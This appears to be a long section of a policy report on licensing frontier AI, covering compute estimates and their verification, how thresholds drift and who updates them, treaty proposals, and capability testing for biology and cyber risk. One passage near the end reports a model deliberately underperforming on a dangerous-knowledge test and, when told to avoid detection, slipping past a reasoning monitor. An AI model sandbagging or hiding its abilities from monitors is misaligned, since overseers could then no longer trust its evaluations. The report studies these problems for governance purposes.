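The guidelines have no separate rule for estimates whose margin of error includes the threshold. The developer compares its best estimate with 10^25 FLOP and either notifies or keeps monitoring. This is reasonable when exceeding the threshold only requires a notification, because a developer that underestimated can send it later. It would work less well for a licence, because a developer that expects to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9.5 × 10^24 and still be within 30% of the true figure. If developers used the margin this way, the effective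 threshold would be closer to 1.3 × 10^25.

A licensing authority could ask for a range as well as a best estimate of the compute used. If the range includes the threshold, the easiest remedy is a better estimate, usually an itemised count based on the model's architecture instead of one based on hardware. If the new range still includes the threshold, the authority should go by the upper end, at least where the higher tier requires approval before training, because it cannot give that approval afterwards. A developer that objects could instead commit to a fixed number of pretraining tokens and a fixed compute budget for everything else, with a total below the threshold, and would have to stop and apply before exceeding either. The developer can check in its logs how many tokens the model has processed during the run, so it would have no excuse for crossing the threshold by accident.

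### Checking a declared figure

All of these estimates come from the developer. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK rely on self-reported figures, and that none of them can independently verify training compute by technical means. EU law does require developers to document their computational resources and energy consumption and to show the records to the AI Office on request, according to the European Commission, which can fine them for breaches. These rules should deter careless reporting, but developers still produce the records themselves.

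Outsiders can repeat the calculation when a developer publishes parameter and token counts, as DeepSeek did. Otherwise they have to estimate from indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range, based on Anthropic's remark that it cost "a few tens of millions of dollars." The range for Claude Opus 4, 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, is too wide to show whether the model is above the American threshold. An authority can use such estimates to decide which developers to question, but they could not support a classification that the developer disputes.

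Cloud providers hold better evidence because they already record chip types, chip-hours and power draw for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now. Chip-hours set an upper limit on a run's compute. The 20,000-chip run above would be billed as 28.8 million H100-hours, which at 100% utilisation would amount to about 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. The records are much less useful when a developer owns its chips or splits a run among several providers.

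Electricity use can narrow the estimate. In *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size*, a researcher ran 88 imitation training workloads on two old Nvidia V100 chips and estimated the FLOP without seeing the code. The best estimator combined power draw with other signals and had a median error of 10.4%, compared with 12.9% for power draw alone. The researcher then designed workloads to fool the estimator, which raised the median error to about 25% and in the worst case hid 41% of the operations. At that rate, a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would look like 9.4 × 10^24. The experiment used only two chips, while a data centre can have tens of thousands, so it shows that the idea is worth developing but not that it is ready for use.

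Counting operations inside the chip would be more direct. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against a dishonest developer, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware. Tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, by one estimate he cites, and another four years to spread widely enough.

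An authority could also have part of the run repeated. The developer would save copies of the parameters at intervals and record the data used between them, and a checker would retrain a few segments to see whether the results match. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements and found that three included rerunning declared workloads and four included cryptographic proof of training. Ansari rates cryptographic proofs as still needing research.

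These methods test a run that a developer has declared, or at least one on chips the authority knows about. Finding undeclared runs requires other methods, such as satellite imagery. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in under ten months.

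## Setting and updating compute thresholds

A licensing authority needs an initial compute threshold and a rule for updating it. The rule may matter more, because the amount of compute needed to build a dangerous model falls over time.

### The case for compute as a first filter

In *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, Heim (2024) argues that a threshold should trigger closer scrutiny of a model but should not alone decide which rules apply to it. He later developed this case with Leonie Koessler. He starts from the premise that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes the same link. Heim concedes that this link is perhaps the most controversial part of his case.

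His other reasons are practical. Training compute is a single number that a developer can easily calculate, whereas benchmarks go out of date and data quality has no single scale. The developer can estimate it before training, so an authority can require strong security during the run. A cloud provider can help check the compute figure without seeing the model's design or data.

A compute threshold also exempts most small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Heim assumes that an H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which he calls optimistic. At that price and 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP costs about $13 million in chip time and 10^26 about $126 million. Both figures will fall as chips improve, and smaller organisations will then be able to cross the same threshold.

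For a licensing regime, the best of these reasons is that developers can estimate compute before training begins. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but they settle for compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

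### What a training threshold misses

Heim argues that developers can't easily evade a compute threshold, because cutting compute also cuts capability. But this holds only for a given architecture and algorithm, and developers keep finding better ones. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe one such method, model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a smaller trained model and continues training. They estimate that this cuts training compute by 20% to 76%. At 76%, a model that would have needed 2 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch needs about 5 × 10^24, half the EU's threshold.

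They suggest lower thresholds for models built this way. The authority would then have to keep a catalogue of compute-saving techniques, and developers would always know about new ones first. Heim gives a simpler reply to efficiency gains in general, which is that a threshold is a single number and therefore easy to adjust. This is a good answer provided that somebody has the power to adjust it.

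Inference compute is harder to address because counts of training compute exclude it. Drawing on a 2023 study from Epoch AI, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Beyond that, performance mostly levels off, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times the normal inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. One way to use the extra compute is to have the model make many attempts and keep the best. On one mathematics benchmark, ten times as many attempts helped about as much as five times the training compute.

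Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 operations for inference. Given 10^14 instead, it could perform like a model trained with 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos would treat such a model as having crossed the EU's threshold. (Their own example uses 10^15, which is four orders of magnitude above the normal level, not three as they count.) The amount of training compute that extra inference compute can replace is uncertain, because the estimate comes from experiments that weren't designed to measure it and the study predates reasoning models such as o1.

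Pistillo and Villalobos note that heavy inference may be uneconomic because every request costs more. Cost is a much weaker deterrent for someone who needs a single good answer to a question about pathogens, or for a developer using its own model for research, than for a chatbot with millions of users, since the first two can afford a thousand times the usual price for a few requests. Pistillo and Villalobos propose adding the excess inference compute to the training total, but a model has no fixed inference figure, and whoever runs it can raise the amount after the authority has classified it. The authority would have to make the developer declare a maximum or set a separate limit on the speed of computation.

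Training data can also make a model more dangerous than others trained with the same compute. The Biden administration's executive order addressed one version of this problem by setting a second threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. When Heim wrote, one model appeared to exceed the biological threshold. A second threshold works when the authority knows which data it is concerned about, but it doesn't address general improvements in data quality, which act like any other efficiency gain.

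Efficiency gains, greater use of compute at inference and better data all allow capable models to fall below a training compute threshold. These are good reasons to lower the threshold and to test some models below it. The case for abandoning compute as a criterion is weaker, because no other measure is available before a training run begins.

### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log r years. The table shows this for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The four rates are assumptions, chosen to cover steady to very fast progress.

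| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Which row is most accurate depends partly on what the rate includes. A rate that measures only better algorithms, with training data held fixed, will be lower than one that also includes better data, distillation from stronger models and improved post-training. An authority should care about the broader rate, because learning from a stronger model does not make a model less dangerous. The highest rates are the hardest to project, because a developer that catches up quickly by imitating existing models may slow down once it has caught up.

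Even the slowest rate in the table is awkward for legislators. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that required a run above the American threshold of 10^26 when a law passed could be produced by a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 about two years later. If it falls 16-fold each year, this would take ten months, which is less time than many bills take to pass.

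### How many models a threshold will cover

The compute needed for a fixed capability is falling, but the largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models such thresholds will cover. It projects that the world's total AI compute will grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumes that 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It then divides the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, and runs the simulation 1,000 times.

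| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% interval) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning published their forecast in April 2025, Epoch AI had counted about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% interval, though some were close to the edge. Maldonado reports a later Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027, which is near the bottom of the range Kumar and Manning forecast for that year.

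The growth rate is the forecast's least secure assumption. One source gave 3.4-fold a year and the historical record gave 6.3-fold. The forecast gives the lower rate three times the weight of the higher one, a choice the paper calls subjective. The data also covers only "notable" models, so the medians are probably too low. On the other hand, the forecast includes models that developers release only outside the EU or the US, which those laws would not cover.

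Under the median projections, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP would rise by 32 in 2026 and by 48 in 2028, nearly one a week. An authority that only receives notifications could manage that, but one that had to approve each run in advance might not, and it would face strong pressure to raise the threshold. The drift calculation supports lowering the threshold, since the models just below it are becoming more capable too. An authority that responds only to its workload will therefore raise the threshold when it should lower it.

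### Thresholds that move with the frontier

Defining the threshold relative to the largest model can keep the workload steady. In Kumar and Manning's example, a rule covers, for the next three months, any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model at the start of that period. Their median forecasts for the number of models such a rule would cover stay between 14 and 16 a year through 2028.

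They note that the choice between an absolute and a relative threshold depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from how much compute it used or from how close it is to the frontier. For a biological weapon, the absolute level seems to matter more. A model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become harmless because a rival has trained a larger one. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, a relative threshold rises fourfold too. If the compute needed for the dangerous capability falls to a third over the same year, the ratio of the threshold to the compute needed grows by a factor of 12.

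A relative threshold suits risks that only the most advanced models pose, such as those from abilities nobody has yet had a chance to study. However, a developer planning a run could change tier because of a competitor's decision, and the authority would need to know the size of the largest run, which outsiders can often estimate only within a wide range.

An early draft of SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, tried to correct for drift. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Such a threshold falls automatically as efficiency improves. But it requires a forecast of performance before training, which compute thresholds are meant to avoid, and the legislature replaced it with a plain number.

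### Treaty proposals with two thresholds

Several draft treaties use one threshold for regulated runs and a higher one for prohibited runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that give figures, including *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, a proposal from Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which he has since revised.

| Proposal | Regulated above | Prohibited above | Speed: regulated above | Speed: prohibited above |
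|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s, or 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |

Scher and colleagues would thus prohibit runs a tenth the size of the smallest that Miotti and Aguirre would regulate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists earlier proposals ranging from 10^21 to 10^25, the lowest of which is from Miotti and a co-author.

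Proposed thresholds differ largely because their authors have different goals. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence. Since nobody knows how large a training run must be to be dangerous, they start from sizes that look safe. They set their lower threshold at 10^22 FLOP because models trained with about that much compute have so far seemed innocuous. A run of that size takes around a week on 16 H100s, so hobbyists would not cross the threshold by accident. They would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is deliberately less than existing models such as DeepSeek-V3 used (3 × 10^24), to leave a margin for better algorithms. Between the two thresholds, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each run in writing at the training site, which is a stricter version of Tier 3 in the invented scheme.

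Aguirre set his compute cap at 10^27 because no system had been trained with that much compute when he wrote, so the cap would stop further scaling without banning existing models. His scheme also relies less on compute. He would license systems according to their autonomy, generality and intelligence, with the cap as a "hard backstop" in case those tests fail. At 10^25 he asks only for reporting and registration, although Koopmanschap and Barten class this as a licensing threshold.

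His cap is stricter than it looks because his total for a distilled model includes the compute used to train its teacher, which the EU leaves out. Two laws with the same threshold of 10^27 FLOP could therefore put the same model in different tiers.

The speed limits partly address the problem of inference. Aguirre estimates that 10^18 FLOP/s is about 1,000 H100s running a model, and his prohibition would begin at roughly 100,000 H100s. But he measures the speed of the whole cluster, so a cluster answering millions of unrelated questions could count the same as one working on a single hard problem. Scher and colleagues instead limit speed to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile. Sixteen H100s running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

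A treaty cannot keep lowering its thresholds as efficiency improves, because smaller runs are harder to find. A site with 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation reaches 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten find that a site of that size may use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and that 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms. This is severe but logical, because slower efficiency gains would delay the point at which the threshold has to fall below what inspectors can detect.

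### Who may change the number

In its comments on a draft report by a California policy group, LawAI agrees that thresholds will probably need updating and says exact numbers are particularly likely to become obsolete. Existing laws and bills give very different bodies the power to update thresholds.

In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act adopted under powers in the original one. Kumar and Manning point out that the threshold can move in either direction. It is still 10^25, the figure the Act began with. The Act tells the Commission to amend it when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", because of developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Heim objects to the mention of hardware, since a cheaper chip makes a run less expensive but doesn't change what a given amount of compute can produce. "State of the art"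 is also ambiguous, since it could justify raising the threshold to follow the largest models or lowering it because smaller models have become more capable.

American arrangements are less flexible. California's SB 53 provides for an annual reassessment, but Congress would have to vote to change the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. If that took two years, even the slowest rate in the drift table would produce a ninefold change in the meantime.

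The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, lets an official raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The official must review the threshold at least every two years and take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. The efficiency requirement is odd because such advances are usually a reason to lower a threshold.

Suppose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is exactly right on the day the bill becomes law. At the slowest rate in the table, a model with the same capabilities would need only 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by the first review two years later. The official could only publish a finding that no increase is warranted, which would leave the threshold nine times too high. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, the threshold would be 36 times too high.

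Raising the threshold can leave dangerous models uncovered even if the original threshold is too low, which is where the raise-only rule looks best. Suppose dangerous models need 10^27 FLOP when the bill passes, so that 10^26 covers many harmless ones. If the official waits until the two-year review to raise the threshold to 10^27, the increase cannot take effect for another 180 days. By then, at the slowest rate, a dangerous model needs only about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below even the original threshold. The bill gives the official no express power to reverse the increase.

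Allowing an official to raise the threshold but not lower it makes sense if efficiency gains stall, or if society's defences improve so quickly that only increasingly capable models remain dangerous. Congress might also want to stop an agency from extending its own reach to smaller firms, but it could address that concern by limiting how far the official may lower the threshold without a vote.

A licensing regime should be able to lower a threshold faster than it can raise one, because a delay in lowering it lets some runs finish without the approval they needed, while a delay in raising it leads to some unnecessary applications. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their treaty's technical body change a threshold immediately if inaction posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council, on which the United States and China each have a veto, approved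 it. A national authority could use this design with a longer limit, perhaps six months, and apply the lower threshold only to runs that have not started, so that a developer would not have to stop a lawful run halfway through.

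## Measuring dangerous capabilities for tier assignment

A capability threshold assigns a tier based on what a model can do, such as substantially help someone make a biological weapon. It could catch a small company whose 10^24 FLOP model helps make a pathogen, a case that every compute threshold now in law would miss, but it is harder to apply. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological obstacle to defining compute thresholds but think capability thresholds still need significant work. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation and want policymakers to be able to replace a metric as well as change its value.

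To set a capability threshold, an authority must name a harm, define the ability that would enable it, choose tests, bring out the model's full ability, set a pass mark and decide what an unclear result means. OpenAI has published enough about its own classifications for readers to follow each step.

### From a harm to a definition

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a voluntary policy, covers "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe starts at just over 50 people or $1 billion. An authority enforcing the Act could not adopt OpenAI's thresholds unchanged, because a model below them could still enable a catastrophe as the Act defines it.

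OpenAI tracks three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and research that speeds up AI development. It leaves out nuclear weapons partly because outsiders can't fully study them without classified information, which would be less of an obstacle for a government. Anthropic's voluntary policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The company assesses cyberattack under a separate framework written for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also a compliance document, adds harmful manipulation and loss of control. A licensing authority would need one list for all developers, or two developers with equally dangerous models could end up in different tiers.

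The Preparedness Framework defines two levels in each field.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cyberattack | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
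| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. In the hypothetical three-tier scheme, a developer could therefore need a Tier 2 licence after a High result and Tier 3 approval for its next training run after a Critical one.

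The fixed baselines of 2021 and 2024 are useful because if OpenAI compared each model with whatever the public was already using, every new model would seem to add only a little, even after the total help had become large. The definition for AI research is less suitable for a law because it refers to OpenAI's own researchers, and a small laboratory with weaker staff might get more help from the same model.

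Anthropic also uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significantly helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers helping more expert groups make novel ones. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The division is close to OpenAI's, so an authority could probably set common levels for biology without much argument.

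### Choosing tests and bringing out full ability

Asking people to make a weapon with a model's help would be unsafe, so a developer tests whether the model can help with a difficult part of the work. OpenAI believes that a novice's main difficulties include laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of this kind. In one, scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories, introduced errors and described the failed results. The model then had to work out what had gone wrong.

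The tests for Critical ability in biology measure the potential for harm less directly. In one, the model predicts how well viruses enter cells. The answers come from unpublished measurements, so the model can't recall them. OpenAI acknowledges that this task is less threatening than the design problem it stands in for.

Cyber tests can be more direct, since a model can attack real software in an isolated laboratory. AI research tasks are also fairly easy to sample. OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra fixed 78% of them, which was below OpenAI's threshold for High.

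Models often refuse dangerous questions, so an ordinary test may measure refusal rather than ability. Developers can test a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse, or count refusals as correct answers to get an upper estimate. How they handle refusals can decide the classification. Astra scored 63% on a 60-question test of tacit knowledge, below the 80% pass mark, but 90% when OpenAI counted its 16 refusals and evasive answers as correct.

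OpenAI's framework also calls for testing with the highest settings, the best available scaffolding and, if the developer plans to release the weights, fine-tuning. Even then, the framework treats a score as a lower bound on what users might be able to do with the model. A developer that wanted a lower tier could put less effort into these steps. The authority should therefore specify the minimum effort, including the tools, the number of attempts and the computation allowed for each attempt, and have its own evaluators repeat some of the tests.

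### Setting a pass mark

These are the four tests OpenAI used to decide whether Astra was High in biology. The adjusted scores count refusals as correct.

| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

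For three of the tests, OpenAI describes the pass mark as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The 80% mark on the tacit knowledge test is stricter, because it is the score a panel of experts would get by giving its most common answer to each question. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) put the 80th-percentile expert on that test at 63%. If that were the pass mark, Astra would have just reached it with no adjustment for refusals.

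The choice also matters for ProtocolQA. The median expert scored 42%, so Astra's adjusted score of 45% would have passed a mark set at the median. Some marks are also based on very few people's scores. Only 12 experts took the test on unpublished protocols, so two or three of them largely determined the 80th percentile.

OpenAI had even less information for setting its four thresholds for Critical capability in biology. It based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says the thresholds were difficult to set. Astra did not reach any of the four.

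High is defined by how much a model helps a novice. Comparing the model with experts is convenient but does not follow from that definition, because a model that matches an expert on written questions might help a novice a great deal or hardly at all. An authority that adopted thresholds based on expert scores should publish the reason for each one and set it before seeing the model's score, so that neither the authority nor the developer can change the threshold to get the tier it wants.

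### How many runs a pass mark needs

When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 runs. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10. Suppose a rule put a model in the higher tier if it could complete the attack at least half the time. Ten runs are too few to tell which tier either version belongs in, even though their results fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

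If a model succeeds in a share p of n runs, the Wilson method gives this 95% confidence interval for its true success rate, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is about 11% to 60%, and for 6 in 10 it is 31% to 83%, so both include 50%. The runs don't even establish that the later version is better, because if both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a difference at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time.

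The next table shows what more runs would buy if the observed rates stayed the same.

| Runs | Interval at 30% success | Interval at 60% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11–60% | 31–83% |
| 40 | 18–45% | 45–74% |
| 100 | 22–40% | 50.2–69% |
| 400 | 26–35% | 55–65% |

The number of runs needed to separate a score from a 50% mark is roughly 0.96 divided by the square of the gap. A model that succeeds 30% of the time needs about 25 runs, one that succeeds 60% of the time needs about 97, and one that succeeds 55% of the time needs about 385. Long cyber tests are expensive, so an authority should start with a small batch and run more only if the result is close to the mark. It should fix the maximum number of runs in advance and adjust its statistics for the repeated checks. Otherwise a developer could keep testing until a lucky batch put its model in the lower tier.

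Running a model more times on the same simulated network reduces only the uncertainty about how it performs on that network. The ChatGPT agent system card similarly warns that its confidence intervals mainly reflect how a model's answers vary on the same problems, and can be too narrow when there are few problems. Ten runs on each of ten networks would give the authority a better idea of what the model can do in general than 100 runs on one.

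The authority also has to decide how many attempts the mark allows. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent runs has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. In its cyber tests of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts worked. That rule is reasonable for an attacker who can try many targets, but too generous for one whose first failure would alert the defenders. For a catastrophic attack, a mark of 50% per attempt looks high, because a tool that succeeded one time in five would fall below it, and few people would accept such a tool.

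### Unclear results in practice

OpenAI has several times put a model in the higher class without firm evidence that it belonged there. It first did so in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code, as High in biology, although it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The evidence was mixed. On ten difficult questions that required searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. Seven experts who used a helpful-only version rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 on average, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI chose the classification mainly because earlier models were already close to High, and although each recent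 model had improved only a little, several small improvements could together cross the threshold. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary classification.

Cybersecurity followed a similar course. Capture-the-flag challenges ask a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the score of OpenAI's models on one such exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could be High in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated that way, again as a precaution.

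OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model met the definition. In the most persuasive tests, Astra had to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system without expert guidance, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. It broke the browser in 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some protections, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

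The security company Irregular, an outside evaluator, had less dramatic results. It found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved.

OpenAI's decision seems right, but the definition would also have allowed a different decision. Critical ability requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and a developer that wanted to avoid the level could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not many. OpenAI had agreed to its own rule and could make the final judgement on the evidence as a whole. A licensing authority would face developers whose lawyers could contest its judgement, so it should specify the number and kinds of targets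 before testing begins.

An authority should also decide in advance how to treat an inconclusive result. Under the 50% rule above, a regime that required proof of danger would put both versions of Mythos Preview in the lower tier. A regime that required proof of safety would put both in the higher tier, and one that used the best estimate would put them in different tiers. The right choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

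### What the tests miss

Tests become less useful once models score close to the maximum. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag exercise as saturated and was considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table above. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed an old mark, but not how far above it the model is, which an authority needs to know to separate High from Critical.

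A perfect score can also be misleading. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in a browser component. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor and found two previously unknown flaws. A licensing authority would need new, secret tests and the money to keep replacing them.

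Scores also depend on the tools and help a model is given. In a simulated attack on an online shop, ChatGPT agent failed when given only the goal or hints, but usually succeeded when OpenAI supplied part of the solution code. A test of the model alone might put it in the lower tier even though a competent user could help it succeed. Better tools can also appear after the authority has assigned the tier, so a passing result should have an expiry date.

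Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%, which would change its tier if the pass mark were 75%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately missed, compared with nearly all of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that hid its abilities, though the test does not show that Astra does this without being told to. The Preparedness Framework suggests using a conservative upper estimate of a model's abilities where the developer can't overcome such behaviour, which is sensible but makes the test result less informative.

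The gap between test scores and real harm is the hardest to close. A randomised trial published in 2026 gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Some could use mid-2025 language models and the internet, and the others only the internet. About 5% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without, a difference well within chance. In OpenAI's card from the same period, every model tested scored above the 80th-percentile expert on the tacit knowledge test. So models could outscore most experts on a written test without measurably helping novices finish the laboratory work.

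The trial does not show that the models were harmless. Only nine people completed the tasks, so the result is also consistent with models doubling the success rate. The participants were novices, whereas ChatGPT agent's expert testers expected the greatest benefit for people who already had some laboratory experience. The models are also now more than a year old. The trial is a good reason to doubt that a high test score proves danger, but it is weak support for putting a current model in a lower tier. Authorities could learn more by paying for larger trials with newer models, although results that take months would come too late to set the tier of a model that is ready for release.

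### Testing during training

Capability indicates risk more directly than compute or spending does, but test results come too late to decide whether a run may start. The authority can still use them to control training if it approves the run in stages and has the developer test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

OpenAI already does something like this under its framework, which calls for testing a checkpoint when a model might pose a severe risk before release. In response to the 7 August "cannot rule out" finding about an unreleased model, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It separately held back a large reinforcement learning run for a future version, partly because of the Hugging Face breach, and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)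 cites both the breach and the preliminary evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training. A developer can therefore pause development without losing the model, though OpenAI chose when to test and when to resume.

Under the hypothetical scheme, each Tier 3 approval could cover a quarter of the planned compute. The 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would take about 146 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so its developer would have to test a checkpoint about every 37 days. The authority would need to judge the results within days, because idle chips are expensive. It could let training continue during the review if the previous checkpoint had scored well below the threshold.

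A checkpoint can appear safer than the finished model will be. Before post-training, a model may be poor at following instructions or using tools, so the developer would have to give a copy some quick post-training before testing it. The tests should also continue through reinforcement learning, when much of the improvement may come. Because ability can rise between tests, the score that triggers a pause has to be lower than the score considered dangerous. If scores could rise by 15 points between checkpoints and a score of 50% was considered dangerous, the authority would have to pause the run at 35%.

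No checkpoint exists yet when the authority decides whether to let the first stage begin. For an established developer, the authority could test the previous model and presume that a larger run will produce one at least as capable. OpenAI did something similar when it decided to plan as though every new model could be High in cybersecurity. A new developer has no previous model to test, so the authority would have to base its decision about the first run on the planned compute.

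## Measuring autonomy

"Autonomy" has at least three meanings in proposals for classifying AI, and a tier rule has to specify which one it uses.

- Task length: how long a job the model can finish without human help.
- Permission: what the people running the model let it do without their approval.
- Persistence: whether the model could keep running after its operator tried to stop it.

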